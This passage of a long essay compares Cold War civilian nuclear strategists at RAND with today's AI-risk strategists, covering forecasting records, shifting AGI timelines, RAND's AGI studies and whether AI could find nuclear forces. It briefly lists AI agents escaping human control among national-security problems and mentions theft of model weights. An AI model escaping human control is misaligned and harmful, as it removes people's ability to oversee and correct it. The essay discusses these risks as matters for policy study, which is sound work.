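| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd scored higher than most people on the two tests. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

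During the missile gap, the Air Force had the most to gain from high forecasts, and its forecasts were the highest and the least accurate. AI company leaders also had the most to gain and made some of the highest forecasts, but theirs were close to the truth. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy", and Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of coming true by December 2027.

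Forecasters in general did better in other assessments. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to one survey expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. That respondent was more accurate than Todd, who in August 2025 expected only 32 per cent a full year later. The median forecast was far off on only one benchmark, a test of computer hacking, where it was 20 points too low. Respondents also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did.

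Expertise also gave little advantage in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the gap between the best and worst groups was not statistically significant. Individual superforecasters and experts were more accurate than the public but less accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, for which such rules work well.

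Todd thinks his forecast was too slow partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate between the earlier and faster ones. The AI-risk community's record is therefore good but not uniquely good. Its members did well mainly by taking a steep trend seriously when most AI researchers did not.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

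The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. They had expected the best score on a test of repairing real software to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario.

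The group's forecasts moved towards earlier dates during 2026:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and Eli Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is mid-2028 |
| August | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |

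A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than automated coding. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

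Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised all their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the work. The forecasters calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. The chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. If the chance had been 40 per cent under a rival model, the result should shift the odds between the two models at least tenfold towards the rival.

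The group deserves credit for publishing the failure and listing possible causes before it was sure of them. But an official who had planned around the August dates would have had to start again in November, largely because of one report on one company. Such forecasts are good enough to show that a government should prepare for very capable AI soon, but they are a poor basis for a plan that works only if AI arrives in a particular year.

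### From AI to governments

In the same November post, Lifland and his colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warned that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Their forecasting record is much more relevant to their predictions of when such a system might exist than to their judgments about whether China would sign an agreement, keep it or try to steal the model.

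Superforecasters had the best records on world politics and some of the worst on AI, so their skill did not carry over. There is no reason to assume that skill at forecasting AI carries over to world politics any better. Delaney's one-in-four estimate for deterrence by sabotage rested on three probabilities about what the Chinese or American government would believe or do, and someone who knew exactly when superintelligence would arrive would still have to guess all three.

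Strategic advice mostly consists of conditional forecasts, such as "if the United States threatens sabotage, China will negotiate". Nobody can score that forecast unless the United States makes the threat, and even then there is only one result to learn from. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats conditional questions as an open challenge even for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. The success of AI forecasters also makes a good forecasting record a weaker reason for a government to listen to outside experts. The government can increasingly buy good ordinary forecasts from a start-up, so it needs those experts more for questions that nobody has learned to score.

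Most of the successful forecasts were also about American models that anyone could test. They do not show that the forecasters could tell whether a secret Chinese project exists, which they would need to do to avoid the imaginary races Belfield warns about.

### What RAND expected of 1984 and 2000

RAND also forecast technology and politics together. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, which RAND had invented to collect expert opinion without letting the most senior or persuasive person dominate. Experts on six panels answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Between rounds they saw a summary of the group's answers, and those who disagreed with the majority had to give reasons. Everyone could then revise their answers. On repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths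 of its original width.

The last column here is an addition.

| Prediction | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| Treating some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | French doctors reported the first clear success in 2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Something close to this in the 2020s |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No fusion power station by 2026 |
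| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | None |
| Effective ground-launched defence against ICBMs | By 1984 | None |

RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the successful predictions, though American women could already get the pill in 1964, when the predictions were made.

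The forecast about IQ tests shows how experts' predictions can become less accurate as they converge. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which included the right decade. After the organisers clarified the question and asked again, the range narrowed to 1984–2000, which missed it.

The panels misjudged governments most clearly on space. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that the experts gave narrow ranges for the next 15 years because the space agencies had firm timetables. Engineers might well have built a small Moon base by the 1980s if funding had continued. But Congress had started cutting NASA's budget before the first landing, and once the United States had won the race, it had little political reason to go on. A forecast of what AI companies will build by 2030 also assumes that governments and investors will keep letting them build it.

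The panel on war put the chance of another major war at 10 per cent within ten years and 20 per cent within 25 (the report's summary says 25 per cent). None came, but that would also have been the likeliest result if the true chance had been 2 per cent or 40. Its members were more informative about causes:

| How a major war might start | Share of the risk |
|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45 per cent |
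| Escalation of a small war already under way | 37 per cent |
| Accident | 11 per cent |
| Surprise attack without a crisis | 7 per cent |

RAND had made its name studying surprise attack, which the panel thought the least likely cause of war, perhaps because bombers and missiles had become better protected. Even so, the panel's figures fit Gavin's complaint that the strategists had paid too little attention to political disputes. One of the panel's 42 proposals for preventing war was to answer provocations with force in identifiable, increasing steps. The United States tried this on North Vietnam about a year later.

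Of the 82 respondents, 20 were engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians or logicians and 12 economists. The group included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but only one military officer. Gordon and Helmer regretted that they had not set up a panel on international relations. Their descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000 covered sea farming, personality drugs and mining on the Moon, but not the future of the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

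Herman Kahn also forecast poorly. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations and said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that these would arrive by 2000. About 45 per cent of the innovations did, according to Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds much of the world's AI-risk research. It judged Kahn and Wiener extremely overconfident, if they meant the figure literally.

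### RAND under Jason Matheny

Coefficient Giving has also funded RAND. Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, after working in both the AI-risk community and the security profession. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and in 2007 published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then managed the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments, which produced the first superforecasters, and later ran the research agency that sponsored the tournaments. He founded a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and served in the Biden White House.

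Under Matheny, RAND set up the Technology and Security Policy Center. It houses the Geopolitics of AGI initiative, which commissioned the papers by Perry World House and RAND. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biological threats. RAND took in well over $300 million a year, mostly from the federal government, so this was at most about a twentieth of its income, but a much larger share of what it spent on advanced AI.

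*Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report their largest training runs. Critics thought a foundation worried about distant catastrophes had bought influence over policy, drawing attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. Some RAND staff feared for its reputation for objectivity. That month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee objected to a government plan to fund AI safety research, reportedly at RAND. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts.

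The charge of self-reference is about the quality of the work, and RAND can answer it by publishing work that outsiders can check. The charge of bought influence is harder to answer. Unlike the Air Force during the missile gap, Coefficient Giving does not profit from alarming estimates, but a donor with strong beliefs can still influence which questions analysts ask and whom they hire without changing their conclusions.

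RAND has published work that such a donor might not have wanted. Its strategists criticised MAIM, a sabotage proposal from one of the best-known organisations in the AI-risk community. This is only modest evidence of independence, because someone can fear superintelligence and still think sabotage is a bad idea. Mazarr's argument that superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and give nobody sudden dominance is better evidence, because he is questioning part of the reason for alarm.

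### What RAND's analysts have written about AGI

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They argued that AGI might produce:

1. a "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive military advantage;
2. broader shifts in economic and military power;
3. amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction;
4. artificial agents that escape human control;
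5. instability, as countries race for AGI or fear that a rival is ahead.

A policy that helps with one problem can make another worse. Rushing to build a wonder weapon first, for example, leaves less time to make AI controllable and gives rivals more reason to panic. The AI-risk community worries most about losing control to AI, while strategists have traditionally studied shifts of power and instability. Listing these problems together makes it harder for either group to propose a solution that ignores the other's problem. Mitre and Predd later presented the wider initiative in a webinar, *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2026).

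In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They fear that governments could enter an all-out race because each might expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt rather than try to win this race or slow it. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a while would not be a disaster. That would make the strategy useful whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2040, which matters because the forecasts change so much. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also made resilience central to competing in AI.

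Other RAND analysts have looked for a basis for cooperation. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need a way of living with AI that keeps them in meaningful control, and that this requires sufficiently stable relations between rival states. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) returns to game theory, which Charles Hitch had found disappointing. In Root's models of the AGI race, adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, can create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading.

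RAND has also revived its old practice of war games. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and experts responded to a pandemic caused by a virus that AI had helped to create. In another scenario, described in the *Infinite Potential* report on "Two Moonshots", players learned from American intelligence that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The scenario resembles the missile gap, except that the designers wrote the Chinese decision into the script. The game can show how Americans might react to such a report, but not how likely the report is to be true.

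The authors' backgrounds are mixed, though few came from the AI-risk community:

| Work | Authors' fields |
|---|---|
| Mitre and Predd | Mitre planned defence strategy at the Pentagon, and Predd is an engineer |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Frelinger is a defence analyst, and Mueller is a political scientist who has written on preventive war |
| Predd and colleagues | The group includes Edward Geist, a historian of nuclear war, Benjamin Boudreaux, a philosopher, and Matt Chessen, a former diplomat |
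| Jackson | A physical scientist who has worked on terrorism and disaster response |

RAND is weaker evidence for AI-risk strategists than its president and donors suggest. The AI-risk community helped put AGI on RAND's agenda, but the people writing about strategy there are mostly security and public policy professionals.

Technical people have contributed more directly on narrower questions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by a team led by the computer scientist Sella Nevo, lists 38 ways to steal a trained AI model and describes five levels of security, the highest meant to stop the most capable states. The work required people who knew how AI companies store their models and people who knew how intelligence services steal. Lifland's warning about Chinese theft depends on this kind of work at least as much as on his forecasts.

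### Could AI find every nuclear weapon?

Some people in the AI-risk community fear that advanced AI could end nuclear deterrence by finding all of a rival's missiles and submarines, so that a first strike could destroy them. Sam Winter-Levy, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, examined this possibility in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and later in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They think AI could make nuclear forces easier to find but is unlikely to make a successful first strike possible.

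Some arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. If a country has n hidden launchers and the attacker has a probability p of finding and destroying each one, the chance of getting them all is

p^n,

if the results are independent. With 100 launchers and a 99 per cent chance against each, this comes to only 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a 99.95 per cent chance against each, and he cannot rehearse the attack on the real targets.

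AI researchers know most about how p might improve. They can judge whether a model could detect a submarine's faint sound in ocean noise or recognise a camouflaged launcher in thousands of satellite images. They can also tell when the formula is wrong. The same model would probably examine every image, so it would tend to succeed or fail on many of them together. A single breakthrough might therefore expose nearly all the launchers at once, or a good type of decoy might hide nearly all of them.

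Nuclear experts know what an attacker must still do after AI finds a target. A mobile launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour during an ICBM's half-hour flight could end up anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres if it can leave the roads. The attacker would have to keep tracking it and redirect the missile, or fire from much closer. Crews can also use tunnels, switch off their radios or change their routes when they learn that an attacker can track them. Better algorithms also cannot find a submarine if its sound never reaches a sensor.

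Specialists also disagree with each other. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces much more vulnerable. In 2015, Austin Long and Brendan Green showed that the American navy had been far better at trailing Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War than most outsiders realised. This is evidence against assuming that submarines are safe because the sea is large. It also means some of the best evidence on the question is still secret, so AI researchers without clearances cannot see it.

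RAND had already brought specialists in AI and nuclear security together in workshops that Geist and the engineer Andrew Lohn held for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Some participants doubted that AI would ever be good enough to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and others thought it might threaten stability well before it could find them. A third group pointed out that an enemy could deliberately deceive the AI, which matters a great deal to a president who has to rely on it for a first strike.

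Superintelligence might find methods that no expert has thought of, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani cannot rule out the danger. But building new sensors and putting them in the oceans or in orbit would still take time, and a rival might see them and respond. How much time depends on how much AI could speed up manufacturing, which is mainly a question for AI researchers and engineers. Neither they nor the nuclear experts can calculate how few surviving warheads would deter a particular government, which Brodie and Wohlstetter also disagreed about.

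## What the cases share, and how far AI resembles the bomb

The outsiders in the eight cases differed in what they were good at, what they could find out, and how soon anyone could show they were wrong.

| Case | Question | Outsiders' main skill | Access to data | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodie, 1945–49 | How can a country be safe if it cannot stop atomic bombs? | History of war at sea | Public sources only | None from nuclear war |
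| Bomber bases | Where should SAC keep and refuel its bombers? | Economics, logic, engineering | Secret plans and officers' help | Months of hostile briefings |
| Strategic stability | When does fear of an attack cause one? | Economics of bargaining | Little, but the theory needed little | A few crises, hard to interpret |
| Missile gap | Would SAC survive Soviet missiles? | Systems analysis | Secret forecasts, badly wrong | Satellite photographs from 1960 |
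| Survival | Could the United States recover from a nuclear war? | Physics, systems analysis | Bomb tests, but nothing on whole societies | None |
| War plans and Vietnam | How can a president use force in steps? | Economics, bargaining theory | Secret plans, intelligence, interviews | None on the plans, plenty from Vietnam |
| MAIM | Would threats of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence? | AI research | Public sources, with little on Chinese leaders | Published criticism only |
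| AI forecasts | How fast will AI improve? | AI research, forecasting | Models that anyone can test | Within months |

Some of the verdicts on the four tests are close calls.

| Case | Correct? | Original? | Adopted? | Beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodie, 1945–49 | Mostly | Partly | Slowly | Probably |
| Bomber bases | Advice yes, estimate of losses doubtful | The solution, not the danger | Mostly | Yes |
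| Strategic stability | Theory yes, advice on Berlin doubtful | Mostly | Partly | Mixed |
| Missile gap | Wrong on the threat, right on protecting forces | No | Partly | Mixed |
| Survival | Probably too hopeful | Yes | Only the cheapest part | Unclear |
| War plans and Vietnam | Plans yes, bombing no | Partly | Yes, but SAC kept the overkill | Plans a little, bombing no |
| MAIM | Doubtful | Mostly | Not so far | Untested |
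| AI forecasts | Closer than most | Partly | Partly | Too early to tell |

Outsiders did best on questions they could settle by counting, when hostile readers could check the count. The bomber study, the AI forecasts and the Pentagon analysis of who started the fights in South Vietnam all fit this pattern. So does *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND historian and Albert's wife. She worked from 39 volumes of congressional hearings, and Betts calls the book a classic.

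Brodie is an exception, because he was mostly right despite having no secret data and no feedback. His argument needed very few assumptions, while Kahn's forecast of recovery needed a great many. If each assumption independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, there is an 81 per cent chance that two assumptions are both true, but only a 35 per cent chance that ten all are.

Vietnam is an exception in the other direction. Feedback is useful only if the government is prepared to act on it, and Johnson continued the bombing for more than three years even though it was plainly failing within months.

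Access to classified information helped Wohlstetter's team assess the bases, but it also misled them about the missiles. The worst errors were about what another government wanted or would tolerate, as in the missile gap, Vietnam and probably MAIM. Most professionals did no better on those questions. The exceptions were the intelligence officers who expected North Vietnam to accept some damage, and Zasloff and Donnell, who had interviewed members of the Viet Cong.

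In at least four of the cases, officers or officials had noticed the problem first, and the civilians worked out what followed from it. The cases are also less independent than they look in a table, because Wohlstetter, Schelling and Ellsberg each appear in several and six of the eight involve RAND.

### The charge of false science

P. M. S. Blackett attacked the civilian strategists in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. His wartime group had studied actual attacks on submarines, while the new analysts put exact figures on a war that nobody had fought. He also thought the nuclear balance was much more stable than Wohlstetter did, because a few surviving bombs would be enough to deter. The Spectator's editorial *Trigger Fingers* (1961) welcomed his article and agreed that the deterrents on both sides "really deter".

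Wohlstetter denied any such break with wartime practice. In a 1968 paper for RAND, he wrote that studies like his had grown out of operational research in the Second World War. The quarrel was still going in 1985. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, reviewed a history of the strategists in The New York Review of Books, and Wohlstetter wrote in to say he had answered both Zuckerman's charges and Blackett's.

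The missile gap supports Blackett's argument, because Wohlstetter and Rowen calculated to the nearest few per cent what a Soviet missile force that did not exist would do to SAC. The study of bomber bases mostly does not support it, because its main comparison depended on ranges, fuel and prices that engineers could measure.

The strategists' opponents could also miscalculate. When the Senate debated missile defence in 1969, scientists on both sides published calculations of how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to investigate the experts' conduct. Its committee found that his opponents had made most of the errors, though critics objected that a professional society should not judge a political debate.

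The political scientist Philip Green made a fuller case in *Deadly Logic* (1966) and in his earlier essay *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*. He complained that Kahn put the dead from a "likely" attack anywhere between 2 million and 90 million, with no principle for choosing a figure, so nobody could repeat the analysis. He thought a calculation made an opinion look more substantial than it was. He also wrote that nothing in the subject, apart from the secrets, was beyond a competent intellectual.

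In one of Schelling's experiments, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles and kept the money if their divisions matched. They often agreed, usually on an even split. Schelling thought enemies could agree on limits in war the same way. Green objected that the players came from the same culture, did not hate each other and had little or nothing at stake. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had run similar experiments after making the players somewhat hostile, and his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's.

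Vietnam supports Green, since the leaders in Hanoi did not respond to light raids as Washington had hoped. But no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have included governments with very little culture in common. That is the limit Schelling thought most conspicuous, and it has held for eighty years. (Fear of retaliation explains part of this, but several nuclear powers have also fought enemies who had no bomb.)

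Green also said that the strategists' methods described policies they had already chosen and did not validate those policies. McNamara's percentages for assured destruction are a good example. The bomber study is a counterexample, because in 1952 the team did not know which system it preferred.

### Conscience, politics and money

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist, objected to the strategists although he knew their mathematics well. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found his *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) more strongly felt than his technical books. According to Public Books' *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, the book was a response to Schelling, and Rapoport considered strategic reasoning only one limited kind of rational thought. He compared the strategist to a chess player who would lose all interest in winning if he came to see the pieces as living souls.

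This charge is unfair to the individuals, since Ellsberg and his colleagues pressed for war plans that would kill fewer people. It more fairly describes assured destruction, with its tables of Soviet dead.

Rapoport had a technical point as well, which was that restraint can pay when the same two players face a prisoners' dilemma again and again. Suppose that in each round both sides get 3 if they hold back and 1 if they both arm, while a side that arms alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose also that the rival copies whatever the first side did last time, and that there is a probability w of another round. The most profitable way to cheat, unless w is very low, is to arm every other round, for 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Holding back is at least as good if

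3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²),

which means that w is at least 2/3. Around 1980 Rapoport entered this copying strategy, "tit for tat", in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and it won.

Governments in an arms race face each other again every year, which favours restraint. But a successful first strike leaves the victim no next round in which to reply. Rapoport's argument is therefore a good answer to people who thought an arms race inevitable, but a poor one to Wohlstetter, who worried about a single attack.

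In 1971 the 27-year-old Colin Gray published "What RAND Hath Wrought" in *Foreign Policy*. He accused the civilians of applying ideas about nuclear deterrence where they did not fit, with too little feeling for politics. Brodie replied in "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" but conceded a good deal. Vietnam and the missile gap both support Gray's criticism.

It is less clear that a better grounding in politics makes strategists agree or makes them careful. Gray became a well-known civilian strategist himself, and *Remembering Colin Gray* (Heuser, 2020) records that he set up a policy institute in Washington with Keith Payne. In 1980 the two argued that the United States should plan to win a nuclear war.

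The civilians' best-known defender was Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who had recently run the British Foreign Office's research unit on arms control. Bull (1968), in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, noted that critics had questioned the civilians' methods, usefulness and even honesty. He thought some of the attacks were important and others too scurrilous to deserve a reply. He made the modest claim that the civilians had given a reasoned course to governments that might otherwise have only drifted. He did not expect them ever to have the standing of doctors or architects, because people will always disagree about whether anyone should study what a state does with its armed force.

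Schelling's work on surprise attack fits Bull's defence well. It gave officials a reason to care about an enemy's fears, which few of them had considered part of their job.

On honesty, a writer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that many strategists lived on government contracts at institutes that were independent only in name. RAND's interviews in Vietnam are mixed evidence on whether such contracts shape findings, since the same project produced Gouré's welcome findings and Kellen's unwelcome ones. Contracts may have more effect on which analysts officials invite to give briefings than on what analysts write.

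### Why have civilians at all?

Betts answers that somebody has to decide how large the defence budget should be and what to spend it on. If no civilians understand armed forces, either ignorant civilians will decide or officers will decide alone. Officers are badly placed to criticise their own service. Andrew Krepinevich, who harshly criticised the army's doctrine in Vietnam, ended his career as a lieutenant colonel. Perry Smith wrote unflatteringly about Air Force planning and still became a major general, but he had a patron. Betts was not a neutral judge, because he was defending his own field when universities were losing interest in it.

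The war plans support him. General Power could ignore the other services' objections to SIOP-62, but he could not ignore a defence secretary whose staff had read the plan.

But Betts was arguing for civilians who know a great deal about military affairs, not for outsiders in general. He describes a second generation of scholars who, from the late 1970s, worked with declassified documents, interviews and history. Some found that many civilians had been wrong about American targeting because they had inferred it from deterrence theory. Others challenged the official estimates of NATO's weakness in conventional forces, much as somebody at RAND might have done with the missile forecasts in 1959.

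Military officers also did analysis. Glenn Kent, an Air Force colonel who had impressed Power with his work on the war plan, moved to McNamara's Pentagon in 1962, at the height of the Whiz Kids' influence. He later became a general and described the work in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. In 1964 he led a study which found that the Soviet Union could offset American efforts to limit the damage of a nuclear war for less than those efforts would cost. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*, Huntington (1963) saw officers in general as needing more expertise while losing political influence, which left some of them bewildered and frustrated.

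### The outsiders nobody remembers

People remember RAND because it mattered. Suppose that outsiders offer governments 100 strategic ideas, of which 10 are good, and that historians later write about 8 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones. A reader of those histories will find that 8 ideas out of 17, or 47 per cent, were good. (The numbers are invented.)

Disasters are at least as memorable as successes, so the bias does not run only in favour of the outsiders. It leaves out the many proposals that nobody took up. The nuclear cases can therefore show what good or harm outsiders are capable of, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a given outsider will be worth hearing. The histories may also be slanted. In *A Litany of Horrors*, Johnson complained that *Soldiers of Reason*, which its publisher called the first history of RAND, was too admiring.

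The physicists are missing from the RAND story. They resemble today's AI researchers much more closely than Wohlstetter does, since they understood the weapon itself and had helped to make it. Hatz collects several studies of their efforts. Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. American proposals after the war would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Some very powerful people seriously considered these ideas between 1944 and 1951, but the ideas failed as the Cold War set in. The Soviet government saw the American plan as an attempt to keep the American lead.

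Counting only the RAND civilians as the precedent leaves out technically informed outsiders who were heard at the highest level but got very little of what they asked for. They may still have been right about the danger and unlucky in the politics.

The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because it went through the same rivalry with hardly any civilian strategists. *Moscow's Defense Intellectuals* (Lambeth, 1990), first written in 1970, describes a community of them that was only beginning to form. By 1970 the Soviet Union had missiles in silos and on submarines and was negotiating over arms control, so a country could acquire protected forces without its own equivalent of Wohlstetter. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet officials could read what the Americans published, and an adviser like Schelling might have made Soviet generals less inclined to strike first.

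Then there is the war that never happened. Forty years of peace between the superpowers sounds like strong support for the theory, but the arithmetic is disappointing. Suppose that with good strategic advice the chance of nuclear war was 0.2 per cent a year, and with bad advice 1 per cent. The chance of getting through forty years is then

0.998^40 ≈ 92 per cent with good advice, and

0.99^40 ≈ 67 per cent with bad advice.

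Someone who initially thought the advice was equally likely to be good or bad should end up only 58 per cent confident that it was good. These figures are also invented, but any pair of small probabilities gives a similar result. Hatz reports that other scholars share this worry about learning from a single case.

### AI as a setting for outsiders

The works that Hatz reviewed compare technologies, dangers and institutions. She found that the comparison can be useful even where AI and the bomb differ, because it gives people a vocabulary and examples of failures to avoid, and makes bold proposals respectable. She also suspects that AI is changing so fast that, before researchers finish studying the most relevant part of nuclear history, a different part may become more relevant.

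The argument about AI-risk strategists compares *advisers*, so a different set of contrasts matters.

| | Early nuclear strategists | AI-risk strategists |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | The government | Mostly private firms |
| What the technology is for | Weapons, and later power stations | Almost any kind of work |
| Existing civilian experts on strategy | A few historians | A large profession |
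| Who pays | Mainly the Air Force | Donors, firms and some government money |
| Proof of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Disputed |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The wartime bomb project cost less than $50 billion by its figures, while investment in AI data centres has passed $400 billion. The American government is not the main builder of advanced AI and cannot run its development in secret as it ran the bomb project.

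This changes how strategists get information. The Air Force could give Wohlstetter its war plans because it owned them. An AI-risk strategist who wants to know what the newest models can do has to ask a company or work for one, and if he works for one, his employer has a great deal to gain from some answers. Advising the government is also less useful than it was, because the government may not be able to carry out the advice. SAC never had to negotiate with the owner of its bombs, but in February 2026 the Defense Department was in open dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over safeguards.

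AI-risk strategists have more rivals for the government's attention than the RAND strategists did, because AI has civilian uses. Few people outside the armed forces lost anything when the Strategic Air Command moved its bombers. A limit on computing power affects hospitals, software firms and universities, so economists and lawyers have as good a claim to be consulted as strategists do.

The bomb may be the wrong precedent for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to get is more like genetic engineering.

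The outsiders in those other histories had standing because they knew the technology better than officials did. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on limits to their own experiments with genes. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the police wiretapping feature of a government encryption chip, and the plan for the chip soon collapsed. The RAND civilians, by contrast, were better than SAC at comparing plans, but mostly did not know more about bombs or bombers. Members of the AI-risk community are more like Blaze when they talk about models, since they know the technology, but when they talk about China they are trying to compare plans as Wohlstetter did at RAND.

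In 1946 Brodie had hardly any civilian colleagues. The founders of the field then built centres at Princeton, Columbia, Harvard and MIT, and an institute in London, and by 1968 Bull could call the civilian analysts a distinct profession. Newcomers today therefore have people to learn from and be corrected by, but fewer unexplored questions to take up. But several speakers at the 2026 meeting said that policymakers do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers do not understand nuclear operations or how leaders behave in a crisis.

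Brodie could also start from two explosions that nobody disputed. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested in an essay for the meeting that AI may never have its "Hiroshima moment" and may spread more like electricity did. Even the bomb's spread was open to doubt. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but President Truman seems not to have fully believed it even long afterwards. AI-risk strategists have to persuade officials that the danger exists before advising them on it, and their forecasts become part of their case for being heard.

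The Air Force gave RAND a purpose as well as money. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote that a good analysis starts and ends with the Air Force's objectives, though the analyst may refine them on the way. This was a serious limitation, since the Air Force wanted more missiles, but it also meant that the officers who would have to carry out a plan spent months looking for mistakes in it.

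AI-risk strategists choose their own objective, usually to prevent a catastrophe, and their donors generally share it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the 2026 meeting. Such donors leave strategists free to tell the Pentagon it is wrong, but they are less likely than hostile colonels to find mistakes in an argument whose conclusion they already believe.
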